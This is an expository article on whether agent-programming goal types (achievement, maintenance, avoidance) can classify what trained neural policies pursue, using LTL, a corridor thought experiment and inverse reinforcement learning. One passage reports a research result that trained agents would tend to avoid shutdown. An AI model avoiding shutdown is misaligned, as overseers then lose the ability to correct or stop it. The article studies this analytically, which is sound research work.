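# Can the categories of achievement, maintenance and avoidance goals classify what neural networks learn to pursue?

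## What are achievement, maintenance and avoidance goals?

Achievement, maintenance and avoidance goals are categories that computer scientists use to sort the objectives of an agent, meaning a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. An achievement goal requires the agent to bring about a state at least once, after which the goal is over. A maintenance goal requires the agent to preserve a state and to restore it if something disturbs it. An avoidance goal requires the agent to prevent a state from ever occurring. Driving to an address is an achievement goal, keeping a room at 20 degrees is a maintenance goal, and never letting the car run out of fuel is an avoidance goal.

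The categories come from software in which a person writes down the goal. Neural networks learn their behaviour through training and contain no written goal, so it is not obvious that the categories apply to them.

### How programmers came to sort goals

Much of the vocabulary developed in belief-desire-intention (BDI) programming. A BDI agent stores beliefs about the world, goals, and the plans it has committed to, and the program can read and change these entries while it runs. Several early agent languages stored sequences of actions rather than goals in the everyday sense. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues call such a sequence a "goal-to-do". They wanted languages to include the "goal-to-be" as well, a description of the state the actions are meant to bring about.

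Their example is a shopping agent whose list of goals contains the statement that it has bought two philosophy books. The program stores the rules for visiting the shop's website, searching, filling the cart and paying separately. If the agent goes through these steps and still does not believe that it has bought the books, the statement stays on the list and the agent can try again. If the program had only a list of steps, it would have nothing to check the outcome against.

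*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) tried to organize the growing number of goal types by separating action-based (or procedural) goals from state-based (or declarative) ones. Action-based goals include the perform goal, which is the goal to execute certain actions. Among state-based goals, achievement goals and query goals (goals to have a piece of information) concern a single state, and maintenance goals concern many.

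*Goal Representation for BDI Agent Systems* (Braubach, Pokahr and colleagues, 2005) describes a museum cleaning robot that has all four types of goal. Patrolling the museum at night is a perform goal, because no particular state of the museum counts as having patrolled it. A piece of litter gives the robot an achievement goal, which is to get that litter into a bin. To do this, the robot may need to find a nearby bin with room left, which is a query goal. Throughout, it has a maintenance goal to keep its battery charged.

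The avoidance category, which is not in the 2008 taxonomy, comes from requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system must do before anyone builds it. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde's 2001 survey of that field, describes a method called KAOS, in which analysts label each goal with a keyword such as Achieve, Maintain or Avoid. Achieve goals generate behaviour, because something has to happen to satisfy them, while Maintain and Avoid goals restrict it. In the survey's worked example, a train control system for the San Francisco Bay Area, one Avoid goal is that no train enters a closed gate.

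Whether avoidance deserves its own category is debatable. Of the six methods and platforms that Braubach and colleagues compared, only KAOS had an avoid goal, and they observed that it works just as a maintenance goal does at run time. *Describing objectives*, a short online guide to how programs select actions, also treats avoiding a state as maintaining its opposite. Van Lamsweerde's train example shows how easily the label changes, since the train must maintain a safe stopping distance to serve a higher goal, which is to avoid collisions. For a declared goal, then, the choice between "maintain" and "avoid" can be largely a matter of phrasing.

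### The types as formulas

Computer scientists often write these goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about whole runs. A run is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and LTL treats its states s₀, s₁, s₂, … as an endless sequence. Letters such as p, q and r stand for conditions that are true or false in each state. The diamond ◇ means "now or at some later point", and the box □ means "now and at every later point". ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and U means "until".

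| Goal type | Formula | What has to be true of the run | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | ◇p | p holds in at least one state | A driver reaches the airport |
| Maintenance | □p | p holds in every state | A freezer stays below zero |
| Avoidance | □¬q | q holds in no state | A hiker never goes over the cliff edge |
| Maintenance up to a point | p U r | p holds until r does, and r does come | A helper holds the ladder until the painter is down |
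| Reactive maintenance | □(¬p → ◇p) | whenever p is false, p later becomes true again | A household buys milk each time it runs out |

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues give all of these formulas except the one for avoidance. They write a perform goal as ◇done(a), where a is an action, and a query goal as ◇(Bp ∨ B¬p), which means that the agent eventually believes p or believes its negation. Both formulas begin with ◇, so in logical form they are achievement goals with unusual targets. The avoidance formula □¬q is the maintenance formula with ¬q in place of p, so avoiding q is the same as maintaining ¬q.

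KAOS adds a triggering condition, P. An Achieve goal has the form P ⇒ ◇Q, where the double arrow means that the goal applies every time P holds. One such goal is that a train on any block of track eventually reaches the next block. When the train gets there, the goal immediately applies again, so an Achieve goal may never be finished. Maintain goals have the form □(P → Q), and Avoid goals have the form □(P → ¬Q).

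Authors also disagree about the word "achievement". Agent programmers usually use it for ◇p, which requires only that p hold at some point. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in its section *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, calls that a "transient goal" and reserves "achievement" for a condition that must be true in the final state. The two definitions differ when an agent can leave a state it has reached. A driver who gets to the airport and then turns round has satisfied ◇p but not the textbook's condition.

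The reactive formula □(¬p → ◇p) is weaker than it seems. In any run that satisfies it, ◇p is true in every state. If p is true in a state, ◇p is true there too, because the diamond covers the present, and if p is false, the formula guarantees ◇p. The formula is therefore equivalent to □◇p, which means that p never becomes false for good, however long the run goes on. It doesn't limit how long p may stay false in between, or require the agent to be the one who restores p, so a household satisfies it even if a neighbour always brings the milk.

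Programmers settle for less than strict maintenance, □p, because it requires the agent to prevent every lapse, which sometimes means refraining from an otherwise useful action. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues point out that such restraint takes more advanced reasoning than the simple conditions in their framework can easily express. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) makes the same distinction using a robot's fuel. On the reactive reading, the robot goes to refuel once the level has dropped below a threshold, while on the proactive reading it is expected to avoid situations that would lower the fuel that far.

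Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, cover both readings of a maintenance goal, using the example of a Mars rover that must always keep enough charge to return to its base. The program creates a recovery goal when this condition fails, and a preventive goal when a look-ahead mechanism predicts that it will fail. They define both as achievement goals, so the program maintains a state by pursuing a series of achievement goals.

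Avoidance is more than a rewording of maintenance when maintenance is reactive, meaning that the agent waits for a violation and then repairs it. This works for a battery, which a robot can recharge after it runs low, but not for avoiding a collision, because the robot cannot undo one.

### The life of a declared goal

A declared goal is an entry that somebody has written explicitly into a program, and that the program can consult and drop. In the scheme of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, such a goal is suspended when the program first adopts it, because the program may be busy with something else. When the program activates the goal, it generates a plan and executes it step by step. The program can suspend the goal again if something more urgent turns up, and an active goal ends when the program drops it.

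Each goal carries its own conditions for these moves. The formal notation is g(C, E, S, π), where S records whether the goal is suspended or active and π is its current plan. The program checks the conditions in C while a plan is under way, and those in E when there is no plan or the plan has run out. The goal types differ in what a programmer puts into these slots:

- An achievement goal has a success condition s and a failure condition f, which marks the goal as no longer reachable. The instruction "drop if s or f" goes into both C and E, and a further entry in E lets the program activate the goal without waiting for any special condition.
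- A reactive maintenance goal for p has the entries "activate if p is false" and "suspend if p is true", both in E. It has no drop condition, so it remains available for as long as the agent runs.

Braubach and colleagues instead leave a satisfied maintenance goal active but idle, with no final state to reach. They also gave their robot's battery goal a separate target of 100 per cent, which the robot has to reach before the goal goes idle again. With only a single threshold of 20 per cent, the robot would go to the charger when its battery fell below that level and stop charging as soon as it was back at 20.

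The two types are usually distinguished in this literature by whether the agent drops the goal or keeps it once it is met. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the examples of an autonomous car, which discards its destination on arrival, and a thermostat, which keeps its temperature range after the room has reached it. However, the formula ◇p doesn't require the agent to drop the goal. It is true of a run if p is true in at least one state, whatever happens next. A robot that bins a piece of litter satisfies it whether it then rolls away, parks beside the bin for the rest of the day, or takes the litter out and bins it again every hour. The museum robot moves on because of the drop condition, which is a rule of the program.

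Programmers can change the rule for when an agent drops a goal. GOAL, a language designed by de Boer and colleagues, has a default policy of "blind commitment", under which an agent drops a goal if and only if it believes it has achieved that goal. A programmer can override this with an explicit drop command. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define a second version of the achievement goal by leaving C empty, so that the agent finishes its current plan even if it succeeds early. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) still uses much the same design for simulated rescue boats. Each of the boats' goals has one test for success and another for being unachievable, and a separate step drops any goal that meets either test, even if the goal came true by luck before the plan was complete.

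In BDI programs, the rule generally responds to the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. If the wind blows away a piece of litter that the museum robot has memorised, the robot keeps heading for the spot until it can see that the litter has gone, then drops the goal. Likewise, an agent that falsely believes it has succeeded would stop too early.

### What a trained policy contains

A policy is the rule that picks an agent's next action based on what the agent observes. In the systems discussed here, the rule is a neural network. It takes the observation as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to them. The last layer produces a score for each available action, and the program converts the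 scores into probabilities and uses them to draw an action at random. The calculation repeats for the next observation. Some networks also carry numbers forward from one step to the next as a kind of memory.

The weights of such policies are learned, and the standard method is reinforcement learning. The policy starts with more or less random weights, so it acts badly at first. It interacts with an environment in episodes, which are bounded stretches of interaction ended by the environment or a time limit. Some tasks divide into episodes more naturally than others. *Agent Design Space* contrasts a robot's task of taking coffee to someone, which ends eventually but at no fixed time, with the task of keeping the same robot stable, which may go on forever. Engineers commonly divide even endless tasks into episodes for training.

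The programmer does write a reward function, a rule that gives a numerical score to what happens at each step, for instance one point for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. A training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the weights. In one of the simplest methods, known as REINFORCE, the adjustment after an action a in response to an observation o is

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | o).

Here θ is the set of all the weights, π(a | o) is the probability the network gave the action, and G is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. The gradient ∇ log π(a | o) is the direction of change in the weights that would make the action more probable, and α is a small number that scales the change. An action followed by a lot of reward becomes more likely in similar situations. Over many episodes, these small changes can turn random actions into competent behaviour.

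The reward function belongs to the training program, and a trained policy can run without it. The network's weights shape which action follows which observation, but they contain no line that reads "reach the coin", no success condition, and no list of goals from which the program could drop one. Giving one point for a coin also doesn't establish what goal, if any, the network has learned, because policies that behave differently outside training can earn the same reward during it. Something in the network may still function as a goal, but if so, it was produced by training and has no label identifying it.

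### Declared and attributed goals

Under the definition in van Riemsdijk and colleagues, ◇p is not a policy's goal simply because every run of the policy satisfies ◇p. They first define a goal as a mental attitude that represents preferred courses of events, then find this too weak because an agent with a goal does more than hope. Their final version adds that the agent "has chosen to put effort into bringing about" those courses. This addition separates a goal from a specification of behaviour, the kind of formula engineers verify software against. For example, "eventually at the bottom" correctly describes a stone rolling downhill, but it is not the stone's goal.

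They also consider an agent made up only of plans, which its programmer wrote to bring about the right results. They say that such an agent's goals are only a specification of what it should do. A trained policy resembles this agent, except that nobody wrote its plans. If having a goal requires a stored attitude that influences the agent's decisions, then a policy's good behaviour is not enough to show that it has a goal.

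A more modest way to speak of goals is to attribute them to a system because they explain or predict what it does. People readily do this with animals and with each other, without access to a list of goals. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) applies the idea to very simple programs that follow rules and have no goals. It proposes algorithms with which these agents could come to see themselves as if they were goal-directed. On its account, such an agent becomes truly goal-directed only if it adopts the goal it has discovered, which means letting that goal shape its later behaviour.

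Anyone who can read the museum robot's program can see that its litter goal has a drop condition and its battery goal has none. A trained policy has no such entry to read, so an observer who attributes a type of goal to it has to justify that choice by correctly predicting what the policy will do in situations where the types would lead to different behaviour.

The question is whether an observer can tell from a trained policy's behavior which of these types of goal, if any, to attribute to it. One proposed test for an achievement goal is to keep the episode running after the policy succeeds and see whether the policy stops. To test for a maintenance goal, an experimenter can disturb a state that the policy seems to maintain and see whether the policy restores it. To test for an avoidance goal, the experimenter can place the policy near a boundary it has never crossed and see whether it keeps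 away.

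## What would a policy with each type of goal do differently?

Policies with different types of goal can behave identically under training conditions, so someone who watches only ordinary episodes may be unable to tell which type of goal a policy has.

### The lamp and the heater

A corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, with a heater in cell 0 and a lamp in cell 7. An agent starts in cell 0, and at each step it can move one cell left, move one cell right, or stay where it is. The episode ends when the agent enters cell 7. After training, it walks from cell 0 to cell 7 in seven steps in every episode.

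An observer could explain this behaviour with any of these goals:

- Reach the lamp (achievement).
- Stay at the lamp (maintenance).
- Keep at least 7 cells from the heater (avoidance).

An agent with the maintenance goal has to reach the lamp before it can stay there. An agent with the avoidance goal starts too close to the heater, and cell 7 is the nearest cell far enough away. Since both start in the wrong place, the strict formulas □p and □¬q are false from the first state, so the two goals have to mean "get into this condition as fast as possible and then keep it". All three goals lead to the same seven steps. The episode ends just when the agents might begin to differ, so running more episodes would only repeat those steps.

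Now suppose the experimenter removes the rule that ends the episode at 7. Suppose also that each agent remembers having reached the lamp, notices changes in the corridor, takes the shortest route, and stands still when its goal gives it no reason to move. The table shows how each agent would respond to four treatments that all start with it at the lamp.

| Goal | Experimenter leaves the agent at 7 | Experimenter pushes it to 4 | Experimenter pushes it to 10 | Experimenter moves the heater to 10 |
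|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the lamp | Stays at 7 | Stays at 4 | Stays at 10 | Stays at 7 |
| Stay at the lamp | Stays at 7 | Returns to 7 | Returns to 7 | Stays at 7 |
| Keep at least 7 cells from the heater | Stays at 7 | Returns to 7 | Stays at 10 | Walks to 3 |

Letting the episode run on doesn't distinguish the agents, because one that is staying at the lamp to maintain its goal looks the same as one that has finished and has nothing else to do. After a push to cell 4, only the achievement agent stays there, because it has already met its goal. After a push to cell 10, only the maintenance agent comes back. Moving the heater affects only the avoidance agent, which goes to cell 3, the nearest safe cell, because cell 7 is now three cells from the heater. Each intervention singles out one agent, so any two of them are enough to tell all three apart.

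The achievement row depends heavily on the assumption about memory. A policy without memory chooses its action from the current observation alone, so if it were pushed to cell 4, it would walk to the lamp again, as it did the first time it was there.

The table also doesn't separate the types of goal cleanly. The last goal could be reworded as "maintain a distance of at least 7 cells" without changing any entry in its row. The last two rows differ in the content of their goals, since one concerns a single cell beside the lamp and the other a whole region defined by the heater. The push to 4 is the intervention that helps identify a goal's type. If the content is "at least 7 cells from the heater" in both cases, an agent that only had to achieve this once stays at 4, while an agent that has to maintain it walks back. To separate avoidance from reactive maintenance, the experimenter would need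 a threat that the agent can see coming, such as a heater that moves slowly along the corridor. An avoidance agent would step back before the gap fell below 7 cells, and a reactive agent would do so afterwards.

The answers also depend on which goals the experimenter considered. An agent whose goal is to stay exactly 7 cells from the heater returns when pushed to either 4 or 10. An experimenter who tried only those two pushes would conclude that its goal was to stay at the lamp. They would correctly classify the goal as maintenance but misidentify what the agent was maintaining, and would discover the mistake only when somebody moved the heater.

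### What a finite run can settle

Every experiment ends, but the formulas of linear temporal logic describe infinite runs. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study what an observer can conclude from the part of a run seen so far. They call that part definitive for a property if every possible continuation of it has the property. Once the agent has reached the lamp in cell 7, "eventually at the lamp" is true whatever happens later. Until then the agent might still arrive, however long it has taken, so no finite run can refute the formula. A single moment away from the lamp refutes "always at the lamp", but no finite period spent there can confirm it.

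| Claim | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| ◇p (p at some point) | Yes, when p occurs | No |
| □p (p always) | No | Yes, when p lapses |
| □¬q (q never) | No | Yes, when q occurs |
| p U r (p until r) | Yes, when r occurs and p has held until then | Yes, when p lapses before r |
| □◇p (p infinitely often) | No | No |
| After every lapse, p is true again within k steps | No | Yes, when k steps pass without p |
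| After this particular push, p is true again within k steps | Yes | Yes |

Reactive maintenance, which reduces to □◇p, is the hardest to test, because Amjad and colleagues show that no finite run confirms either □◇p or its negation. An agent that has stood in cell 4 for a million steps after a push could still walk back to the lamp and stay there forever, and an agent that has returned after each of fifty pushes could fail to return after the fifty-first.

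This also matters in ordinary software. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rule that a program component must receive notifications infinitely often after it registers. Developers can attach code that runs when a rule is satisfied or violated, but doing so for this rule would waste their time because neither piece of code would ever run.

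Another problem with □◇p is that an agent with no goal can satisfy it. Given unlimited time, an agent that moves left or right at random in the corridor, turning back at the ends, will keep returning to cell 7 with probability 1, so it passes the test for maintenance.

A deadline solves both problems. The experimenter pushes the agent to 4 and checks whether it is back at 7 within k steps, so the test ends after at most k steps. The shortest way back takes 3 steps, and a random walker follows it one time in eight. With a deadline of 9 steps, the random walker gets back about 34 per cent of the time. Repeating the test with a tight deadline makes luck an implausible explanation, because the chance that a random walker returns within 3 steps after each of ten pushes is about one in a billion. But a policy that samples its actions will sometimes take a wrong step, and it would then fail a test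 with a deadline of exactly 3 steps.

A test with any deadline can also miss behaviour that is merely slow. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring running systems, describes a system that always gives a recognisable signal after an error, but in some runs gives it later than any waiting time fixed in advance. Similarly, an agent that always returned to the lamp, but after delays with no upper limit, would fail the test on some pushes whatever the value of k.

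A finite run can confirm ◇p, but that doesn't establish an achievement goal, because "eventually at the lamp" is true of all three agents. Only the achievement agent does not go back after a push to 4, and "it never goes back" is an "always" claim, which a finite run can refute but not confirm. The test for stopping therefore needs a time limit too. Programs that infer LTL formulas from recorded runs have the same limitations.

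### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often look for a reward function instead of a formula. The field is called inverse reinforcement learning. Its basic problem is to take an environment and a policy that is optimal in it, and to work out which reward function the policy maximises. The answer is almost never unique. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three reasons for this:

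- If every state earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the one observed. No experiment can exclude this explanation.
- Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged.
- Two reward functions that really do differ may favour the same behaviour in this particular environment.

They call both the constant reward and the arithmetic changes "representational" unidentifiability, which they consider superficial because it hardly matters whether an agent counts its rewards in dollars or cents. They call the remaining problem "experimental" unidentifiability.

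The corridor has plenty of the experimental kind. If the agent prefers earlier rewards, a reward of 1 for entering cell 7 and nothing elsewhere makes the seven steps optimal. So does a reward of 1 for each of the cells from 7 to 10, or a reward of 1 for cell 7 and 50 for cell 10. Training episodes end at cell 7, so the agent can never collect the rewards beyond it during training.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as every reward function under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in each state visited during training. The paper's example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin at the end of each training level. Rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level both belong to the set, and only a level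 with the coin somewhere else can distinguish between them.

They treat the rewards of unvisited states as free to vary because changing them does not affect the rewards received in training. This is right in the corridor, where the agent cannot get past cell 7 before the episode ends. It is less safe where an agent could have gone to an unvisited state but chose not to. If that state had carried a large enough reward, going there would have been the better choice, so the agent's actions give some evidence about its reward.

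Krakovna and Kramar then ask what such an agent would do in a new state where it has the option to shut down. Assuming that training picks a goal from the set at random and that the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, they prove that it avoids shutdown for at least n out of every n + 1 goals, where n is the number of states it could reach from the new state and keep revisiting. They reason that the agent can get a reward from shutdown only once but can get one each time it revisits a state. The proof therefore doesn't cover goals that end after one success, so the prediction depends on the type of goal. The assumption that the agent learns a goal at all is also one of those they would like to see examined.

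### Choosing the environments

According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most work in the field had inferred rewards from behaviour in one fixed environment. Amin and Singh instead let the experimenter choose a series of environments and watch the same agent in each. One of their examples is a grid with movable walls. The agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, and some of those paths run through another square, y. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps y is too, but less so. The experimenter moves the walls and finds that the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. This shows that y is rewarding and gives an idea of how the two rewards compare.

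They then consider an experimenter who can decide where every action leads from every state. The method has two stages.

1. The experimenter pairs up the states and offers the agent a choice within each pair: stay in this state, or switch to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the most rewarding state. The same procedure finds the least rewarding one.
2. For every other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. By adjusting α up or down and halving the remaining range each time, the experimenter finds the point at which the agent is indifferent. That point gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

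The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error. For the corridor's eleven cells and an error of 0.01, that is about fifteen experiments.

The result assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment and that its reward function never changes. It also requires an experimenter who can make a step from cell 4 land the agent in cell 7 or cell 0 at random. Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic, so they also tested an experimenter who can only build walls. In simulated 10 × 10 mazes, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The experimenter chose each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged 0.27, which is small enough to tell a reward of 1 from a reward of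 0. The lowest average error was 0.97 when the mazes were random, and more than 5 for methods that used a single maze.

This method is also limited as a way to find a goal's type because its reward functions assign one number to each state. If cell 7 gives a reward of 1 on every visit, the best response to any push is to go back, so this reward describes "stay at the lamp". To describe "reach the lamp", the state has to include whether the agent has been there before. This turns eleven states into twenty-two, and only the first arrival at cell 7 is rewarded. After that there are no more rewards, so any behaviour is optimal. An experimenter who infers rewards over the eleven cells alone therefore rules out achievement goals in advance.

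The assumptions are harder to accept for current AI systems than for simulated agents in mazes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that designed experiments can identify a goal in principle, but think the necessary assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on large language models. They studied one such agent, based on GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through a text version of a grid towards a goal square. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. This makes failures hard to interpret, because an agent that doesn't return after a push may have no reason to return or may be unable to find the way.

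In one version of the task, Arghal and colleagues placed a key in the grid with no door for it to open. The agent still reached the goal square in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The agent could have had a second goal of collecting keys, or it could have been distracted by an object that usually matters in such puzzles. We can't tell which from these runs. Arghal and colleagues also made changes that should not matter, such as rotating or mirroring the grid, and found no significant difference in performance. A similar check would be useful in the corridor, where a mirrored layout should produce mirrored responses to every push.

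### Predicting an agent before anyone has watched it

Amin and Singh let the experimenter watch the agent in each new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the harder problem of predicting what an agent will do in a new environment from its behaviour in the old one. Their assumptions favour the observer. The agent has an internal model of cause and effect, and always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The model is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment. The observer also knows these results, and can see the utility the agent is maximising.

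Even so, the observer may be unable to rule out any decision. In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The system then moves to a group of patients whose blood pressure another drug keeps high. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that disagree about these patients but agree on everything seen in training, so the training data cannot show which one the system has. In one model, treatment 1 succeeds 80 per cent of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20 per cent of the time. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds 40 per cent of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

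They work out how far behaviour narrows the possibilities. Let Δ be the advantage that the agent sees in treatment 1 over treatment 0, on a scale from −1 to 1. In this example, the lowest value of Δ that is consistent with the data is

P₁(high pressure, success) + P₀(high pressure, failure) − 1,

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed in training under each treatment. The numbers are 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The observer could exclude treatment 0 only if this were above zero. Neither probability can be larger than the share of patients who had high blood pressure in training, so that share would have to be more than half. It was 40 per cent. In general, the more often the agent has already met the new condition, the easier it is to predict. Watching it in several different environments also narrows the range.

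The heater raises the same problem. It always stood in cell 0 during training, so an avoidance agent could have learned either that it should keep away from the heater or that it should keep away from the left end of the corridor. Both beliefs fit every training episode. When the heater moves to 10, an agent with the first belief walks to 3, while an agent with the second stays at 7, as the table predicts for "reach the lamp". An agent that doesn't move may therefore have a goal other than avoidance, or it may have an avoidance goal and the second belief. Pushing the agent to 4 would help, because an avoidance agent returns from there on either belief.

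Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the observer and the agent know only that something about certain variables has changed, not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision in any situation. Information about the new environment, such as the proportion of patients there with high blood pressure, can restore some predictability.

All of this assumes that the observer can see the agent's utility, which is in doubt when a trained policy's goal is unknown. The paper considers an agent that has learned to maximise a substitute for the measured outcome. If the substitute registers a success in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the measured outcome does, the lowest possible value of Δ in the medical example drops from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, the lowest possible value drops to −1, and the agent's behaviour in training gives no information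 about which treatment it will choose.

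## Does a trained policy stop when it has succeeded?

An experimenter can let a run continue after success and watch whether the policy moves on, as the museum robot does after binning a piece of litter. The formula ◇p stays true whatever the policy does next, so this only tests whether the policy has stopped pursuing the goal.

In the scheme of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, a program drops an achievement goal when it succeeds or fails, and drops it immediately if either condition is already true when the program activates the goal. A trained policy might do one of these things and not the others, so it makes sense to test them separately. They also mention a goal of achieving the same thing every day. An agent with that goal would start again after each success, so in a long enough stopping test it would look as if it never finished.

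A policy can also keep acting or stay still for reasons that have little to do with the type of its goal, most of which come from its training.

### Nothing to learn after success

Many training environments end the episode at success, as CoinRun does when the agent touches the coin. In the corridor, the policy has therefore never had to choose an action in cell 7. If the experimenter lets the run continue, the network will produce an action there, as it does for any input, but training has never corrected that action. The network moved right in all seven cells before the lamp, so it may well keep moving right until it reaches the wall at cell 10. An observer could mistake this for a goal of reaching the wall, although the network is only repeating what it learned to do in the earlier cells.

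Longer training episodes don't necessarily help. Suppose each episode lasts 30 steps and the policy gets a reward only the first time it reaches the lamp. After that, no reward remains, so REINFORCE doesn't correct anything the policy does, and walking in circles gets the same reward as standing still. A policy could therefore have learned to reach the lamp exactly once and still fail a test of whether it stands still afterwards.

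A policy can learn to stand still only if the environment offers an action that does nothing and penalizes moving. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) built a small grid with both features. Each move subtracts 1 point, and staying put subtracts nothing. Reaching one corner earns 50 points, reaching the opposite corner earns 20, and the episode ends after three steps or on arrival at either corner. A policy that knows how much time is left learns to head for the nearest rewarded corner if it can get there in time, and otherwise to stay where it is. It has learned to stop because success is out of reach, rather than because it has succeeded. Without the "stay" action, it would have had to keep moving, and an observer couldn't have told that it had given up.

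### Policies without memory

The game-playing agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) used feedforward networks. Such a network has no memory, so it can behave differently after success only if success changes what it observes. For example, an agent trained to touch a lamp can respond to having succeeded if the lamp goes out when touched.

Pardo and colleagues use their "Last Moment" problem to show how a policy can lose reward when it can't observe how much time is left. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for 0 points or jump to state B for 1 point. It can't leave B, and it loses 1 point for every further step there. In a ten-step episode, jumping on the last step earns 1 point, while jumping on the first gives 1 − 9 = −8. A policy that observes the remaining time can wait for nine steps and then jump. A policy that observes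 only that it is in A gets the same input at every step there, so the best it can do is never jump. An observer might conclude that B is not one of its goals.

A policy without memory can pass a stopping test if success is visible, but the result means less because the policy may be responding to a dark lamp just as it would if the lamp had never been lit. A network with memory can learn to distinguish the two cases, but training has to give it a reason to.

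### Rewards that make ending attractive

By convention, an agent receives no reward after an episode ends. This gives it an incentive to end the episode or to prolong it, depending on the reward for each ordinary step.

Suppose the lamp in the corridor gives a reward of 1, every step gives a bonus of 0.02, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1 per cent. From cell 6, stepping onto the lamp gives 1.02 and ends the episode, while standing in any other cell forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. A policy trained to maximise this reward learns never to touch the lamp, and an observer might conclude that it has an avoidance goal. Suppose instead that each step carries a penalty of 0.2, and that a door beside cell 0 ends the episode with no reward of its own. Ignoring the small discount, walking from cell 0 to the lamp is worth 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 and leaving by the door is worth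 −0.2, so the trained policy leaves at once.

Researchers have run into both problems in imitation learning, which trains a policy from recordings of an expert. In the adversarial version, a second network, the discriminator, learns to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the policy. The training program converts D into a reward, often with the formula −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this formula encourages an agent to move in loops near the expert's path, collecting rewards without finishing the task.

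The example has two ordinary states and a goal state that ends the episode. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another policy goes back to the first state once before finishing. Moving from the first state to the second earns 0.3, moving to the goal earns 0.477, and moving back earns nothing. With rewards discounted by 1 per cent per step, the expert's route is worth about 0.77, and the detour is worth about 1.06 because it collects the 0.3 reward twice.

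Kostrikov and colleagues also tested an untrained discriminator, which gave D = 0.5 for everything. The policy saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward at every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, this policy still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The reward contained no information about hopping, but the policy earned more of it by keeping the episode going.

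A formula that is always negative has the opposite effect, because the agent can limit its losses by ending the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects "survival bias" and "termination bias", and argues that a reward function that can take either sign avoids both. However, Kostrikov and colleagues note that one such function tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell a clumsy policy from an expert, so agents commonly learn to finish early. Their remedy is to also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of automatically setting it to zero.

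Two tasks in *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, offer a quick way to check a training algorithm for these biases. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. One task gives a reward of +1 at every step, so the agent should keep going, and the other gives −1, so it should end the episode. If an algorithm produces policies that end the episode early in both tasks, or in neither, it is a poor basis for conclusions about when its policies stop.

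### Time limits

An episode can also end because time runs out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for training environments, calls this "truncation" and distinguishes it from "termination", which depends on the state the agent has reached. Its example is an agent that races laps. If the episode ends in termination, the agent should optimise for exactly the number of laps in the episode, whereas truncation gives it an incentive to drive as though the race were continuing.

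The difference is in one term of the training algorithm. Many algorithms keep an estimate v(s) of the reward still to come from each state s. After a step from s that earns r and leads to s′, the algorithm moves v(s) towards r + γv(s′), where γ is the discount. At a genuine ending no reward remains, so the target is r alone. If the algorithm also uses r alone when time runs out, the policy learns as if no more reward could follow.

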